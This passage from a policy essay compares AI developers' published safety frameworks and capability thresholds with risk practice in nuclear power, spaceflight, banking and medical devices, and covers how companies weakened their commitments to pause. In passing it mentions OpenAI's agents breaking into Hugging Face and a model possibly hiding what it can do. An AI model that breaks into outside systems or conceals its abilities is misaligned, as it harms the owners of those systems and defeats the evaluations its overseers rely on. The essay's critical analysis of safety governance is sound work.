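Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and call their criteria an aspirational benchmark. They didn't score a bank or a reactor operator the same way, so nobody knows how far 34% is from normal practice in those industries. A high score wouldn't prove much about safety either. NASA had many written procedures before the *Challenger* accident, and it would probably have met many of the criteria.

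The study measures what companies wrote, so it can't show what they do. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document similar to a system card. A company with careful staff but a short framework would score badly, and a company could get credit for a capability threshold set too high to flag any model.

Frameworks also change quickly. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026 when it dropped its general promise to pause. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments without a clear explanation. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and removed a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework had named three internal councils that oversaw it, but the revised version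 mentions only an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic for at least explaining its reasons at length.

The study also discloses a conflict of interest, as SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. Without the governance criteria, G42's average would be about 20%, behind Meta and Google DeepMind at about 23%. The scoring may have been fair, but a company advised by the people who wrote the criteria is likely to satisfy more of them.

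G42 also raises the combined score. For example, it got 90% for having a management risk committee, while the next best company got 25%. Stelling and colleagues note that companies outside the leading group may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. Some of the 75% for governance may therefore come from promises that no company has had to keep while launching one of the world's most capable models.

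### The safety indexes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their wider behaviour as well as their frameworks. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. They gave each company a letter grade in each area, weighing the indicators by their own judgement, and the institute averaged the grades.

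| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Safety framework, Summer 2026 | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | 21% |
| xAI | D | F | D | 16% |

OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 is just under the value of a C+, and the institute calls it a C in one place and a C+ in another. The French company Mistral came last of the nine, with an F. It has no public framework, but it signed the EU's code, so it may have given regulators one that the experts couldn't see.

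The two assessments rank the companies in much the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. Stelling and colleagues explain that they looked only at written commitments, and that Meta described more explicitly how harm could happen, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The agreement on the other companies is weaker evidence than it seems, because Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers chose the grades. A SaferAI researcher was also one of Ziosi's co-authors.

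Reviewers for the Summer 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still got the best framework grade, because its document was the most detailed on definitions, thresholds and threat models. A company can therefore get a high overall grade despite a weak stop rule. The index's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

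### Thresholds at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

A capability threshold has two parts, a trigger and a response. The three companies are specific about different parts.

| Company | Trigger | Can outsiders measure it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model reaches a level of ability described in words | No, it takes judgement | A recommended level of security, and a safety case |
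| Meta | Results on test suites for cyberattacks and loss of control. No published threshold for chemical and biological weapons. | In part | Safeguards suited to the danger, such as refusals and monitoring |
| xAI | Scores on benchmarks, with safeguards switched on | Closest to it, although one benchmark is internal | None specified |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, which signal a risk of severe harm, and tracked capability levels, which signal a risk of significant but less severe harm. The company also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, to warn it before a model reaches them. According to the Future of Life Institute, all of these levels and thresholds are qualitative.

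Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research used to be more precise. In early 2025, it gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace of progress as an example. In September, the company changed this to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Google DeepMind (2025) says the revision sharpened the definitions to pick out the most critical threats, while Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's score because the definitions had become less precise. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a definition can single out a more serious danger and still be harder to measure. The loss of precision matters more for a release decision, because two people can look at the same result and disagree about whether progress has accelerated "substantially".

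Google DeepMind is clearer about what should follow. It recommends one of the security levels defined by RAND, with stricter security for a model that can automate AI research than for one that helps with cyberattacks. It adopts RAND's goals but not the concrete measures RAND lists for meeting them. A commentary on the April 2026 version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, is positive about the tracked levels but describes the new governance section as thin and the framework as still dependent on internal judgement.

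Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the framework as more rigorous than its predecessor. For two of its three cyberattack outcomes, Meta first gives the model simple tasks. A model that scores below a set level counts as "moderate or lower" risk, and one that scores above it gets harder tasks. This screen is sensible because a model that fails simple tasks, even after a serious attempt to get its best performance, is unlikely to manage a complex attack.

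Meta has published no comparable level for chemical and biological weapons, possibly because it does not want to reveal its tests. As a result, outsiders know least about the thresholds for one of the gravest dangers.

One of Meta's conditions for its highest risk level also depends on other companies. A release meets this condition if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk. Meta's model wouldn't be unique if a competitor already sold one with the same ability. By contrast, a reactor's pressure limit doesn't depend on the pressure at which other plants run.

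### Whether xAI's numbers track the risk

xAI's framework, dated August 2025, contains the most measurable limits of the three. One of them applies to the model's results on a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The risk that xAI wants to prevent is an attack that kills more than a hundred people or causes over $1 billion in damage. According to Future of Life Institute, xAI doesn't connect its limits to any particular threat scenario or safeguard.

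A limit on how often a model answers restricted questions can stay fixed while the risk grows with each new model. Suppose a company allows its models to answer at most 5% of restricted questions, and two models each answer 50 out of 1,000, so both pass. If 2% of the weaker model's answers would really help an attacker, it gives one useful answer. If 40% of the stronger model's answers would, it gives 20, which makes it 20 times as dangerous by this measure.

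xAI also has a numerical limit for loss of control, but Stelling and colleagues found that it hadn't defined how much of that risk it would tolerate. It isn't clear, then, what the limit is supposed to achieve. Nor does xAI specify how crossing a limit would affect a release, so the reviewers for Future of Life Institute called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". Benchmark limits are still worth having, because they let people notice when a model gets worse. They just can't replace an estimate of harm.

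An earlier draft of xAI's framework also included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. The final framework, published the next month, left them out. Because the thresholds were only in a draft, xAI didn't break a rule in force. But the timing resembles JPMorgan's switch to a new risk model while its traders were over their limit, and xAI should have explained why it removed the thresholds.

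### Medical devices and the total risk

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, has a closer equivalent to a release file than most AI frameworks do. The manufacturer keeps a *risk management file* for each device that records its hazards, safeguards and remaining risks. Before selling the device, the manufacturer must review whether the overall residual risk is acceptable.

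Risks that are acceptable individually can add up to too much, as they could for Wren. AI companies mostly set separate thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a model could stay just under each threshold without anyone assessing its overall risk.

The standard would be harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model than to an insulin pump, which a manufacturer can judge against the use it was designed for. Ziosi and colleagues point out that AI developers also have to consider uses they never intended, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. A developer could still keep one file per model and review the total risk from the dangers it knows about.

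### The cases side by side

For the AI companies in this table, a "breach" means that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

| Case | Who decides | Who checks | Is risk a number? | Where doubts are recorded | Can limits be waived? | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste repository | The operator, under a permit from the Environment Agency | The Environment Agency | Yes, where the operator can reliably quantify it | A register of uncertainties | The risk guidance level is flexible. The permit's limit on waste is binding. | If a risk is above the guidance level, the operator has to persuade the regulator |
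| Space shuttle, before *Challenger* | NASA's managers | NASA's own reviews | Mostly no, though engineers measured damage | The Critical Items List and problem reports | Yes, repeatedly | Flights continued |
| American reactor | The operator, under a licence from the NRC | The NRC | The limits are numbers, such as a maximum pressure | The rule on limits doesn't require a separate list | Safety limits can't, outside an emergency | Shutdown, with no restart until the NRC allows it |
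| Bank | The board sets the risk appetite, and managers set limits | Validators, auditors and supervisors | Yes, for example value at risk | Validation reports | Yes, with recorded permission | Traders reduce their positions or get permission. JPMorgan's often did neither. |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff, and outsiders in some cases | No, it uses ratings such as "low" | Risk Reports, mostly with no deadline | The board can change the policy | Depends on the threshold. Promises to delay depend on competitors. |
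| OpenAI, 2026 | The chief executive or someone he designates | An internal advisory group and a board committee | It defines severity in numbers but not probability | Limitations in the Safeguards Report | The chief executive can accept the residual risk | At the Critical level, development halts until OpenAI writes a standard and meets it |

Putting a number on risk doesn't by itself ensure that people obey a limit. JPMorgan had precise figures but still exceeded its limits hundreds of times, while the reactor operator needs only a pressure gauge and a rule about who may restart the plant. The two nuclear cases are also the only ones that require satisfying an outside body. JPMorgan has outside supervisors, but they didn't intervene to stop its trades.

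### Whether AI has too little failure data

AI companies can object that engineers and bankers have records of past failures, while nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. Stelling and colleagues add that older industries improved gradually by learning from accidents. This approach may not work for AI, because some harms could be irreversible, new abilities can appear before the safeguards are ready, and a model might hide what it can do.

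One reply is that nuclear power and spaceflight also started with very little data. NASA had flown the shuttle only 24 times, all without a loss, before the *Challenger* disaster. By the formula used for Wren's clean trials, that record was compatible with a loss rate of up to 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 12% per flight. The operator of the Cumbrian waste site has to produce a safety case that covers the next few thousand years, which it can't observe.

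The reply has two weaknesses. Engineers in those industries could rely on physics, such as how rubber behaves in the cold or how fast water moves through rock. AI developers have no theory that predicts a model's behavior in untested situations nearly as well. NASA is also a poor example of managing risk with little data, because its managers became overconfident after a short run of safe flights.

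AI companies have an advantage over engineering and finance because many of their tests are cheap. A developer can attack its own safeguards 300 times before a release and repeat the test for the next model, whereas NASA couldn't launch 300 shuttles to measure how often they failed. Developers can also learn from real incidents, such as the Hugging Face breach. Tests and incidents still won't show how often a rare disaster will happen, and results from one model may not apply to its replacement a few months later.

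The shortage of data is therefore a good excuse for not having a reliable probability of catastrophe, but not for most of the other gaps that Stelling and colleagues found. A company doesn't need accident statistics to state how much risk it would accept, to decide in advance what happens if a test is inconclusive, or to appoint an internal auditor.
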